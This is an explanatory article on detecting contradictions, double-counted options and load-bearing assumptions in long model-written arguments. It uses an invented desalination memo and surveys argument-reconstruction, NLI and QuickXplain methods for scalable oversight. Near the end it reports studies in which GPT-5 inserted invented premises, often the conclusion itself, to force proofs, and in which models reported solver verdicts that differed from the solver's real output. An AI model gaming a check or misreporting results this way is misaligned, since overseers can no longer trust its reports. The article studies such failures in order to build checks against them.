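# Checking long machine-written arguments for internal contradiction and hidden redundancy

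## Three faults in long arguments, with an example

Language models now write long arguments on questions whose answers nobody can look up. One might run to forty pages on whether a city should build a new water supply, or whether an AI system is safe to release. A careful reader, or another model, can check such an argument without knowing the right answer, because some faults are in the text itself. The argument may contain claims that contradict or undermine each other, it may count one option or reason twice, or its conclusion may rest on an assumption that nobody argued for.

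Models will probably produce a lot of such text. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) expect that once models match human experts at work on reducing AI risks, their output in that area might far exceed what people write unassisted. They also point out that AI training depends on reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks where neither experiment nor mathematics can provide it. Much of the work on AI risk consists of such tasks.

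### Questions without an answer key

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual when people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments, even though nobody has realistic access to the ground truth (the correct answer, known independently of the argument) or to a widely accepted method for finding it. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a particular chemical causes cancer is not, because laboratories have ways of finding out.

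Many subjects mix conceptual questions with mathematical ones. Someone designing a voting system has to decide which properties a voting rule ought to have, which is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of properties is contradictory is a mathematical one. So even when nobody can settle a question, we may still be able to check whether a particular answer to it is internally consistent.

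In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people have to evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. The category includes philosophy, futurism, some political debate and much AI safety strategy. People in these fields reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they get no later answer that could correct them.

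The test of an argument can also come too late. Deploying a new AI system eventually tests the argument that it is safe to deploy. Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that there are still some workarounds, such as grading forecasts over shorter periods or checking safety arguments for systems that could do little harm. Ethics has no equivalent, because a philosopher can find out whether opinion has converged on a view but can't test by experiment whether the view is right.

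### Judging the argument instead of the answer

Cooper and Oesterheld's group holds that arguments on conceptual questions are easier to judge than conclusions, and built a collection of expert-rated arguments on that premise. Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Suppose Alice proposes it and Bob has two objections. The first is that people's moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences in some cases, such as the trolley problem. The second is that the theory has problems when the amounts of welfare are infinite.

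A reader can say quite a lot about Bob's objections, even though hardly anyone would claim to know whether utilitarianism is true. Both objections are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The one about infinity is easy to make very solid, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice restricted the theory to finite cases. The one about intuitions is more central to the theory, though it will always rely on an appeal to intuition. All of these judgements depend on what Alice wrote, and Cooper and colleagues think this context is a large part of what makes them easier than judging utilitarianism itself.

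They concede that the thesis is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is mostly from philosophy, where few of the big debates have ended but both sides often agree on which arguments matter. Carlsmith makes a similar observation about analytic philosophy, but sees even the remaining disagreement about quality as a reason for pessimism.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, the training removes the mistakes that people notice, and those left will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. So an argument may be easier to judge than its conclusion and still be hard to judge. A general impression of its quality is probably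 unreliable, which is a reason to look for faults that a reader can name and point to.

The wider problem is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) gives two definitions of the term. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training a model. Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The newer definition matters more for long arguments, so here scalable oversight means supervising a model on tasks that its overseers cannot reliably judge unaided. According to the same paper, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

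Proposed methods include debate between models and splitting a hard evaluation into smaller ones. Looking for internal faults is a form of splitting, since "do these two sentences conflict?" is a smaller question than "is this memo right?". Splitting won't always be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely the job was divided. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting helps as long as people can judge each piece more accurately than the whole, and that nobody yet knows how far this holds for AI safety research.

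### Claims, entailment and inconsistent sets

A claim is a single statement from the text that can be true or false. An argument consists of claims called premises and the conclusion, another claim, that they are meant to support. *The scope of logic*, a textbook chapter from the Open Logic Project, uses the definition that premises entail a conclusion if and only if there is no case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is not. A "case" here can be any conceivable scenario. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. A counterexample to an argument is a case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

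Validity concerns only the link between an argument's premises and its conclusion. "Either the butler or the gardener did it; the butler didn't; so the gardener did" is valid. "Oranges are either fruit or musical instruments; oranges are not fruit; so oranges are musical instruments" is also valid, although its second premise is false. A valid argument with true premises is sound, but logic alone can't establish whether the premises are true.

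Many good arguments are not valid. Suppose, for example, someone argues that it will snow in Calgary this winter because it has snowed there every winter so far. The conclusion is reasonable, but a snowless winter is still possible. Policy documents are full of reasoning like this, so a checker (the model or program that looks for faults) would raise far too many false alarms if it flagged every invalid step.

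An inconsistent set is a set of claims that cannot all be true together. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions* gives an example set in a wild animal park:

- There are at least four giraffes at the park.
- There are exactly seven gorillas at the park.
- There are not more than two Martians at the park.
- Every giraffe at the park is a Martian.

The first and last claims entail that the park has at least four Martians, and the third rules that out. The claim about gorillas is irrelevant to this contradiction. The other three form a minimal conflict, an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any single claim is removed.

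Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion form an inconsistent set. An argument with inconsistent premises is therefore valid whatever its conclusion, because no case makes all the premises true and so no case can be a counterexample. A checker that tested only for validity would pass an argument from contradictory premises for building a plant, and would also pass an argument from the same premises for not building it.

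### The desalination memo

In this invented example, an author model (the model that wrote the argument being checked) has written a forty-page memo recommending that a city build a desalination plant, which turns seawater into drinking water. The argument can be reduced to eight claims. The first seven are scattered through the memo, and the last does not appear in it.

1. Rainfall forecasts beyond five years are too unreliable to plan on.
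2. Forecasts show 20% less rain in year fifteen, so the city needs a new supply.
3. The $400 million budget covers both the plant and the pipeline.
4. The plant costs $300 million.
5. The pipeline costs $150 million.
6. The options are the plant, higher water tariffs, charging households more per litre, and doing nothing.
7. Over thirty years the plant is the cheapest.
8. (Never stated) Electricity prices stay as they are.

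Taken singly, none of these would look out of place in a competent consultant's report.

The most obvious fault is that the plant and the pipeline together cost $450 million, but the budget is $400 million. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are a minimal conflict, like the giraffes, because all three can't be true together but any two can. The $300 million plant fits the budget if the pipeline costs no more than $100 million, the $150 million pipeline fits if the plant costs no more than $250 million, and both prices can be right if the budget is at least $450 million. A checker that compared claims only in pairs would find nothing wrong. The contradiction also depends on what "covers" means. If it meant only that the city may spend the money on either item, and the city planned to borrow the rest, there would be no contradiction. The judge, the person or model that decides whether a reported fault is real,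 has to settle such questions.

Claims 1 and 2 have a different fault. They can both be true, since forecasts can show 20% less rain and be worthless, and the city might need a new supply anyway because its population is growing. But claim 1 undercuts the inference marked by "so", because a fifteen-year forecast that nobody can plan on is no reason to build anything. Claim 1 is a self-undermining premise, which means that accepting it removes the support for the argument it belongs to. A strict test for inconsistency would miss this unless somebody first wrote out claim 2's unstated assumption that the forecast for year fifteen is good enough to plan on, which contradicts claim 1.

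A change of mind can look like a contradiction. Suppose that on page 30 the author model had written that a new regional forecast had proved accurate over fifteen years, and that the memo would no longer treat long-range forecasts as unusable. Claim 1 would then be withdrawn and would not conflict with claim 2. Two claims contradict each other only if both are still in force at the end of the text, which also excludes claims that an author attributes to an opponent or assumes only in order to refute them. Withdrawing a claim does, however, affect any conclusions that relied on it. If the author model had used claim 1 on page 6 to rule out a new reservoir, the reservoir would become an option again from page 30 onwards, and the memo would have to address it.

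Claim 6 contains a duplicated option, which is one course of action listed as two or more alternatives. In this city the water tariff is the price households pay per litre, so "the city raises the tariff" and "the city charges households more per litre" have the same truth value in every case. Logicians call such statements necessarily equivalent. The list therefore has three distinct options, not four, and the duplication can distort a decision. A reader who began by giving each item equal weight would put half the total on charging more for water, when it should get a third.

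Reasons can also be double-counted, and this repetition is often harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system writing ten research papers, each with evidence that the system's successor is not pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten papers assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, they can all fail together. The real risk is then much higher than ten independent findings would suggest, even if no single paper contains an error.

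Repetition is not a fault in itself. A long memo should state its recommendation at the start and again at the end, and a difficult point may deserve a second explanation in simpler words. One way to tell whether repetition is harmless is to delete one of the two passages and see whether any count, comparison or weighing of reasons changes. Deleting the memo's closing summary makes it less convenient to read but leaves its case exactly as strong. If the duplicate in claim 6 is deleted, however, the comparison shrinks from four options to three.

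The remaining claim, claim 7, rests on an assumption, claim 8. Desalination uses a lot of electricity, so the plant's cost over thirty years depends on the price of electricity over that period. If the price doubled in year ten, higher tariffs might well be cheaper. Claim 8 is an implicit premise, one that the argument needs but does not state. It is also a load-bearing assumption, meaning a premise, stated or not, without which the conclusion no longer follows.

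The idea of a load-bearing assumption has a history in military planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND report for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) counted an assumption as important if its negation would significantly change an organisation's plans. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and gave an example very close to the memo's. A company that stretches its finances to rebuild its factories may be assuming, without noticing, that interest rates will stay stable for three years.

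Every argument leaves some assumptions unstated. The memo also assumes that the sea will still be there in thirty years, and its conclusion depends on that at least as heavily as on the price of electricity. Dewar separately asks how vulnerable each assumption is to future events. The assumption about the sea is safe to leave unstated because future events are very unlikely to overturn it. An assumption becomes dangerous when it is both load-bearing, meaning the conclusion depends on it, and vulnerable, as the assumption of thirty years of unchanged electricity prices clearly is.

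Whether a premise is shared background or an unargued assumption depends partly on the reader. Late in 2000, Dewar's team suggested to a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume the economy would keep booming. The planner seemed taken aback, then agreed that it would be wise to consider a downturn or two. The market turned before the company had fully done so. Dewar advises showing the list of assumptions to someone who did not help make the plan, because outsiders have found some of the most critical omissions by adding assumptions that seemed to them too obvious to mention.

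## Turning prose into premises and conclusions

Before a checker can look for faults in the desalination memo, somebody has to work out what the memo claims. The eight claims above were supplied ready-made, but a real checker would get only the forty pages of prose. Most structured checks therefore start with a reconstruction, which rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.

The later checks use this list rather than the memo, so their results depend heavily on the list's faithfulness, or how closely it preserves the memo's meaning. If a reconstruction drops a qualification, a checker may report a contradiction that the author model never wrote, which a judge can dismiss by going back to the memo. But if the reconstruction removes a real contradiction, the checker won't report it, and the judge will have no reason to look for it in the memo.

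### Argument mining

Researchers in argument mining were automating parts of this work long before language models could do all of it. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) puts 33 of the field's datasets into a common format, and its tasks show how researchers divided up the problem. Unit segmentation splits a document into spans and marks each one as part of an argument or not. Unit classification labels the argumentative spans, for example as claims or premises. Relation identification takes two spans and determines whether one supports or attacks the other. Applied to claim 2 of the memo, these steps would give a premise ("forecasts show 20% less rain in year fifteen"), a claim ("the city needs a new supply") and a support relation from the premise to the claim.

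Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish linked premises, which support a conclusion only in combination, from convergent premises, each of which supports it independently. The prices of the plant and the pipeline are linked, because neither alone gives the total cost. A diagram that showed them as convergent would make the argument look stronger than it is, because a reader would think the conclusion could still hold if one premise failed. When the group asked GPT-4o to pick the missing part of an argument from five candidates, it averaged about 50 out of 100 on linked structures and 53 on convergent ones, compared with 20 for guessing. Much stronger models have been released since GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

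The hardest step has been finding the spans of text that state the premises and conclusions. According to *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026), systems have become fairly good at classifying relations, but marking out the components in raw text is still a substantial challenge. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*. Their system, which runs on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, found the main conclusion in 92.5% of a set of short textbook arguments. On student essays, it scored only 33 out of 100 for finding spans, while an older system trained for the task had scored 85. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted a span only if it matched the human annotation exactly. A checker can still use a span whose boundary is a few words off.

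With language models, a system can now write sentences that are not in the text. Older systems mostly marked spans, so a sentence like "This makes it the cheapest" could not be understood out of context. Pirozelli and colleagues' system replaces the pronouns and asks the model for the implicit premises behind each inference. It can also merge passages that paraphrase each other, which gives a cleaner diagram. A checker looking for reasons counted twice would have to skip that step, because merging removes the repetition it is looking for.

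### From AAR to GAAR

A diagram of premises and arrows doesn't show whether the premises are enough for the conclusion. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) added a test for this. The researchers wanted to find peer reviews that criticise a research paper on the basis of a false premise, but human annotators disagreed about criticisms that mixed true and false premises or left a false one unstated. So they listed every premise and rated each one separately, which brought the models' ratings closer to those of human experts. They built an engine called AAR (automatic argument reconstruction) to produce the lists.

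AAR has two feedback loops. A model writes a reconstruction and translates it into logic, and a program tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again. Once they do, a model compares the reconstruction with the original and sends it back if it is unfaithful. AAR stops after at most ten rounds and returns its last attempt. Human annotators rated the results 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on average.

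However, AAR did badly on arguments more ordinary than those in peer reviews. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran it on arguments from sources such as debating handbooks and newspaper columns. It distorted 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalise from observed cases, by turning them into deductive ones. In the argument about snow in Calgary, for example, AAR might add the premise that it always snows there in winter, which nobody had claimed. In addition, 32.2% of its reconstructions contained at least one premise that the proof never used. These figures are approximate because GPT-5.2 did the counting.

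The group's own engine, GAAR (generalized automatic argument reconstruction), works in seven steps:

1. A model looks for fallacies. A formal fallacy is an error of logical form, such as "if it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing". An informal fallacy is a fault of content, such as condemning all dogs because one of them bit you.
2. The model writes out the premises, including implicit ones, and the conclusion. Its instructions describe how to reconstruct different types of argument, among them induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation.
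3. The model translates each sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for things, for their properties and relations, and for words like "and", "not", "if" and "every". It also writes a key that explains the symbols.
4. A solver, which is a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together, receives the premises and the denial of the conclusion. If there is no such way, the argument is valid. Otherwise the reconstruction goes back to step 2.
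5. The solver removes idle premises, those that no proof of the conclusion uses.
6. A model translates the remaining formulas back into English with the help of the key.
7. A model acting as grader compares this English version with the original. Accuracy requires that the premises and conclusion match the author's meaning, completeness that no necessary premise is missing, and parsimony that there are no unnecessary ones. A failure on any of the three sends the reconstruction back to step 2 with an explanation.

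Arguments with a formal fallacy skip steps 4 and 5, because a faithful reconstruction of an invalid argument must also be invalid. If the model detected the fallacy incorrectly, the loop might never end, so GAAR lets the model revise its fallacy judgment after a set number of rounds.

All other arguments end up valid, even inductive ones, because GAAR adds a connecting premise, such as "if it has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, it will snow there this winter". This doesn't make the argument any stronger, but it moves the doubt from the inference to a stated premise that a judge can accept or reject.

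Step 2 already produces English premises, but the English version from step 6 shows what the solver actually tested. In one of the group's examples, a debater argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The English version showed that the model had used a single symbol for "we allow" and "we should allow". The grader also rejected a premise about any two practices that prevent this development, because it would cover abstinence as well. In the second round, the model restricted the premise to contraception and abortion, and the reconstruction passed.

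### Reconstructing the memo's comparison

Claims 6 to 8 of the memo show what the steps can and can't do. Both the memo and this run of the steps are invented. Suppose the text lists the four options, states that the plant is the cheapest over thirty years, and recommends building it. A cost table in an appendix uses today's electricity price for all thirty years.

At step 1 the model might note a possible false dilemma, which is an informal fallacy, because the list of options has no reservoir on it. It finds no formal fallacy and writes this reconstruction:

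| Premise or conclusion | Formula |
|---|---|
| P1. The options are the plant, higher water tariffs, charging households more per litre, and doing nothing. | O(p) ∧ O(t) ∧ O(h) ∧ O(n) |
| P2. Over thirty years the plant is the cheapest option. | K(p) |
| P3 (implicit). The city should choose whichever option is cheapest over thirty years. | ∀x (K(x) → S(x)) |
| Conclusion. The city should build the plant. | S(p) |

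In the key, p, t, h and n stand for the four options in the order listed. O(x) means that x is an option, K(x) means that x is the cheapest over thirty years, and S(x) means that the city should choose x. ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x".

The argument is valid because P2 and P3 together entail the conclusion. Step 5 deletes P1 because the proof doesn't use it. But P1 was the list with the duplicated option, so later checks can't find the duplication.

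Step 7 ought to repair this. The memo recommends the plant because it compares well with the alternatives, so a version without them is incomplete. P3 is also inaccurate, because it would commit the city to the cheapest option even if that option left households without water. And a grader that had read the appendix might object that P2 hides a condition about electricity. The second round could then look like this:

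| Premise or conclusion | Formula |
|---|---|
| P1. The options are the plant, higher water tariffs, charging households more per litre, and doing nothing. | O(p) ∧ O(t) ∧ O(h) ∧ O(n) |
| P2. At today's electricity price, the plant is the cheapest of the four over thirty years. | A(p) |
| P3 (implicit). Electricity prices stay as they are. | E |
| P4 (implicit). If P2 and P3 are true, the plant is the cheapest of the four over thirty years. | (A(p) ∧ E) → K(p) |
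| P5 (implicit). If these four are the options and the plant is the cheapest of them over thirty years, the city should build it. | (O(p) ∧ O(t) ∧ O(h) ∧ O(n) ∧ K(p)) → S(p) |
| Conclusion. The city should build the plant. | S(p) |

The proof now needs every premise, and claim 8, the assumption about electricity, is included as P3. Only a comparison with the text, including the appendix, could reveal that assumption. The first version was already valid without it, because a solver takes a premise like "the plant is the cheapest" as given, whatever it rests on. The duplicated option also remains. The solver treats t and h as two different things because they are different symbols and no formula states that they stand for the same policy.

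### How faithful the reconstructions are

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments and called the resulting dataset Arguinas. The arguments average about 270 words, and people wrote 42.8% of them. A typical reconstruction has eight premises. About 41% of the premises are implicit, again by GPT-5.2's count, though presumably GAAR needed some of these only to make the argument valid, and no author would bother to write them down. The share was 38% for the main set of model-written arguments and 42% for *New York Times* columns, so an author model's memo may be slightly more explicit than a journalist's column.

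In the group's tests, all of GAAR's reconstructions were valid. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model GAAR ran on) produced valid reconstructions 59% of the time, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting did so 81% of the time. GAAR's perfect score follows from its design, because it keeps sending a reconstruction back until the solver accepts it, and the researchers then measured validity in the same way, with a model's translation and a solver. The score also doesn't measure whether the original argument was good, since a suitable connecting premise can make any argument valid.

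Faithfulness has no such guarantee. To measure it, the researchers had a model compare two reconstructions of the same argument and pick the more faithful one. Excluding ties, GAAR beat AAR in 79% of the comparisons, but it beat GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt in only 51%. So GAAR on a cheaper model did about as well as a stronger model alone. Running GAAR on GPT-5.2 produced better reconstructions, but at more than four times the cost.

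The group also had a human expert audit both kinds of measurement. The expert examined 209 translations from English into logic and found 99.0% of them correct. In 120 of the comparisons, the expert agreed with the model's choice 89.2% of the time. However, step 7 requires deciding whether a single reconstruction is good enough to leave the loop, which is a different task from choosing the better of two.

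### Errors in the translation into logic

The 99% is surprisingly high, because other recent studies find that models often mistranslate English into logic. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested three small open models. On three standard collections of fairly simple sentences, between 66% and 74% of the translations were correct. On a new collection of long sentences, each with seven to ten properties or relations, only 23% were correct, and many of the others weren't well-formed formulas. Models may, for instance, drop a negation or write "some" where the sentence has "every".

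*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on whether a clause from a real confidentiality agreement entails a second statement, contradicts it or does neither. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the text into logic and a solver worked out the answer, 25.5% of the answers were wrong. The other four models did worse, with error rates of up to 63%. Some translations contained premises the model had made up. For example, one clause only obliged each party to return materials on request, but the translation added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement.

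Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The most obvious is model capability, since Clark and Katz used models with about seven billion parameters or fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable. That can't explain the results on contracts, where the best model was a newer Claude Sonnet. The sentences being translated probably matter more there. GAAR translates premises that a model has just written, which are short, explicit and already close to logical form, rather than the author's own prose. If the model lost some of the author's meaning while writing those premises, the 99% doesn't reflect that loss.

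The studies also measured different things. The GAAR audit checked whether a formula matches its English version. The contract study scored only the final answer, so one invented premise, or one term translated in two different ways, could make that answer wrong even if every other formula was right. Its answer key was also open to dispute, since two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. Under the study's rules, a clause entailed a statement only if the inference needed no unstated assumption, and most of the disagreements were over whether a clause was sufficient on its own. The contract study is probably the better guide for the memo, because a checker needs every step from the original prose to the verdict to work.

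Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book, or that each read a book, possibly a different one. Clark and Katz cite audits that found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48% of sentences. If the translation contains only one reading, the solver's verdict applies only to that reading.

The loop may add errors of its own. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, three times each. When the models had to produce the translation and the proof together, they mostly reported failure if they couldn't find a proof. When the translation was locked before the proof was requested, GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these the new premise was the conclusion itself. It tended to add premises after failed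 attempts. GAAR also sends failed attempts back, and its instructions ask for implicit premises, so an invented premise looks exactly like a legitimate one and only the grader in step 7 can reject it.

A grader can miss a wrong translation, too. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model that Kim and colleagues used to find such errors didn't flag it. Translating the formulas back into English is also unreliable, because the second translation can preserve a mistake from the first. Clark and Katz tried several checks of this kind, as well as asking a model to accept or reject a formula. On the small models' translations of the long sentences, no method scored above 64%; guessing would score 50%.

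Clark and Katz's own method derives the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built grammar of English, then uses a solver to test whether the formula is equivalent to one of those readings, so it does not rely on a model's verdict. The method was right in nearly every case it decided, but it abstains when it can't complete the analysis. When Clark and Katz required every premise and the question itself to pass, they could answer only 26% to 70% of the problems in the standard collections, and a consultant's prose is much harder to parse than those problems.

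A checker should also make sure that the solver runs. Wang and colleagues found that all five models sometimes reported a solver verdict that differed from the solver's actual output.

### From a few paragraphs to forty pages

All these results come from short texts. At 400 words a page, the desalination memo would have 16,000 words, about sixty times the Arguinas average. If single sentences are translated with 99% accuracy and the errors are independent, a reconstruction with eight premises and a conclusion has roughly a 9% chance of containing a mistranslation. We should expect about four mistranslations in a memo with 400 claims.

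Claims are also harder to link when they are farther apart. When Pirozelli and colleagues gave their system the correct spans, it scored 52 out of 100 for connecting them in short medical abstracts, but only 23 in the longer student essays. Larger models may help. In *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task* (2026), moving to a larger FLAN-T5 model raised the score from 45 to 57 for links that can cross paragraphs, the biggest gain for any type of link.

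One response is to cut the document up. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) describes a system that extracts claims section by section, then tests pairs of them for a relation within each section, within a window of neighbouring sections, or across the whole document. Testing the whole document takes many comparisons, because 400 claims make 159,600 ordered pairs, but a narrow window can't connect a claim on page 6 with one on page 30. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (2026) is an entry in a competition to recover the argumentative relations between paragraphs in long institutional documents. Those relations link whole paragraphs, so they are still much coarser than a list of premises.

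A word can also change meaning over forty pages. "Cost" might be the price of construction on page 4 and the total over thirty years on page 25. If a reconstruction uses one symbol for both, the solver may find a contradiction that isn't there, or prove a conclusion that doesn't follow. The memo also has the reverse problem, because it uses "tariff" and "price per litre" for the same thing. The procedure for contracts has a step that aligns equivalent expressions, but that step only has to handle one clause and one statement at a time.

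Authors often qualify a claim far from where they make it. Suppose page 8 of the memo states that the plant will supply all the water the city needs, and page 31 makes an exception for very dry summers. A reconstruction based only on page 8 would be faithful to that page but not to the memo, and a checker that compared it with page 31 would wrongly report a contradiction.

Cross-references can mislead a checker about what the author has argued for. If a memo rejects a reservoir on page 20 "for the reasons given in section 3", a model given only page 20 has to guess those reasons. It will then list them as implicit premises, and the checker may report a claim as unargued when the memo defends it at length.

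As a partial remedy, a checker could reconstruct one step of the memo at a time, with the full memo as context. AAR handled peer reviews in a similar way, giving the model each short criticism along with the whole research paper. We can't infer from the audits of GAAR how faithful these reconstructions would be, and Wang and colleagues leave the connections between clauses of a contract to future work.

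Reconstructing important passages more than once would also be sensible. Pirozelli and colleagues found that runs on the same text varied considerably, and Ryu and colleagues point out that an argument may have several faithful reconstructions. If a contradiction appears in only one of five reconstructions, the judge should first check whether that reconstruction introduced it.

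## Finding contradictions and self-undermining premises

Once a checker has a list of claims, the simplest way to look for contradictions is to compare them two at a time. Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. A model takes two statements and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Small models trained for NLI are fast and need little compute, so a checker can run one on thousands of pairs.

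The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of claims. A list of 200 claims has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If the model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of them, the judge receives about 199 false alarms. Even if five pairs really do conflict and the model finds them all, only about one report in forty is correct. A judge who has dismissed thirty reports in a row may read the next ten less carefully. Longer texts make this worse, because doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

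### Filtering the pairs

Most pairs of claims in a memo are unrelated, so a checker can discard them before it looks for contradictions. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) did this in *LegalWiz* with 50 synthetic legal documents in which they had planted contradictions. Their program paired each sentence with at most five others close to it in meaning. An NLI model labelled these pairs, and GPT-4o rechecked those that the NLI model had labelled contradictory or was unsure about. If the two models disagreed, the program used the more confident model's label.

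On its own, the NLI model found 82% of the contradictions within single documents, but only 37% of its reports were correct. For contradictions between documents, the share of correct reports fell to 16%. The combined system found 89.5% of the contradictions within documents, and 89.5% of its reports were correct. Between documents, it found 76.5%, and about a third of its reports were false alarms. The true detection rates may be lower, because the researchers counted only contradictions that they had planted or that at least one detector had flagged.

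*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a much larger text, a local government's staff policies, with 1,755 clauses and over 1.5 million pairs of clauses. The researchers had planted 100 contradictions. A program picked the 25 clauses closest in meaning to each clause, which left about 31,000 pairs. But a clause that contradicts another can look less similar to it than one that agrees, so a model also wrote a contradiction of each clause, and the program favoured candidates that resembled this invented clause. For "the plant costs $300 million", the model might have written "the plant costs $350 million".

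A small model then screened the 31,000 pairs and kept any that looked even slightly suspicious. That left 490 pairs, including 92 of the planted contradictions, which GPT-5.1 examined one by one. When it saw only the two clauses, it found 81 of the planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it also saw the five clauses before and after each of them, it found 76 and raised five false alarms. Many of the false alarms disappeared because policies often state a general rule and put the exception in the next sentence. The false-alarm count leaves out reports that matched a planted clause with the wrong partner, which makes the system look somewhat better than it was. But a 1% error rate on all the original pairs would have produced about 15,000 false alarms.

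The group also ran the system on unaltered published documents and confirmed three contradictions in a university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies.

### Contradictions that no pair contains

Even a perfect comparison of pairs would miss the conflict between claims 3, 4 and 5 of the desalination memo, whose $400 million budget has to cover a $300 million plant and a $150 million pipeline. A checker could also examine triples, but 200 claims make 1,313,400 triples, and some conflicts involve more than three claims. If the costs of twenty items add up to slightly more than the budget, the conflict may involve twenty-one claims.

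*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a construction in which a conflict can be as large as the whole text. It depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Suppose a city council has voted on the plant ten times, and an appendix to the memo records, for each vote after the first, whether the council kept or reversed its previous decision. The appendix also states that the latest decision is the same as the first. The appendix contradicts itself if the number of reversals is odd, because only an even number returns the council to its first decision.

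Changing a single "kept" to "reversed" therefore makes a consistent appendix contradictory. Deleting any one of the ten claims from a contradictory appendix leaves nine that can all be true, because the missing claim could have been either "kept" or "reversed". The ten claims form one minimal conflict, which a checker would miss even if it examined every group of nine.

Few memos contain anything so contrived, but the example shows that a checker can't establish that a text is consistent by testing all its small parts, whatever size of part it uses.

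### Narrowing a list to a minimal conflict

He and colleagues' own method, QXR, starts from the whole list and works down. It runs in a loop:

1. A model reads all the claims and answers whether they are consistent. If it answers yes, QXR stops.
2. Otherwise, an algorithm called QuickXplain asks the model about parts of the list until it has isolated a minimal conflict.
3. QXR removes a small hitting set, which is a set of claims that includes at least one from every conflict found in this round.
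4. QXR returns to step 1 with the remaining claims.

Hitting sets are useful when conflicts overlap. If the plant's price conflicts with the budget on page 12 and with a loan agreement on page 27, removing the price resolves both conflicts. A user can divide a long list into overlapping groups, and QXR then looks for one conflict in each. The researchers treated the whole list as a single group in their experiments, so each round found one conflict and removed one claim from it.

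Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain in 2004, originally to find which requirements in a set cannot be met together. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) proves that the algorithm works and gives an example with eight elements. The table below applies it to the memo's eight claims. The table assumes that the model answers every query correctly, and it counts only strict contradictions, which excludes the tension between claims 1 and 2.

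| Query | Claims tested | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict to find. |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Consistent | The conflict needs at least one of 5 to 8. |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | Inconsistent | It doesn't need 7 or 8. |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | Inconsistent | It doesn't need 6, so 5 belongs to it. |
| 5 | 5 | Consistent | It also needs at least one of 1 to 4. |
| 6 | 1, 2 and 5 | Consistent | It needs at least one of 3 and 4. |
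| 7 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Consistent | 4 belongs to it. |
| 8 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Consistent | 3 belongs to it. |
| 9 | 3, 4 and 5 | Inconsistent | It doesn't need 1 or 2. |

When a conflict might span both halves of the list, QuickXplain searches each half with claims from the other half still in the query. Here it keeps claims 1 to 4 in the query while it searches claims 5 to 8, then keeps claim 5 in the query while it searches claims 1 to 4. Testing each half separately would have missed the conflict, because claims 1 to 4 are consistent with one another, and so are claims 5 to 8.

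QXR would then remove one of the three claims and use a tenth query to confirm that the other seven are consistent. Checking every pair would have taken 28 queries and found no contradiction.

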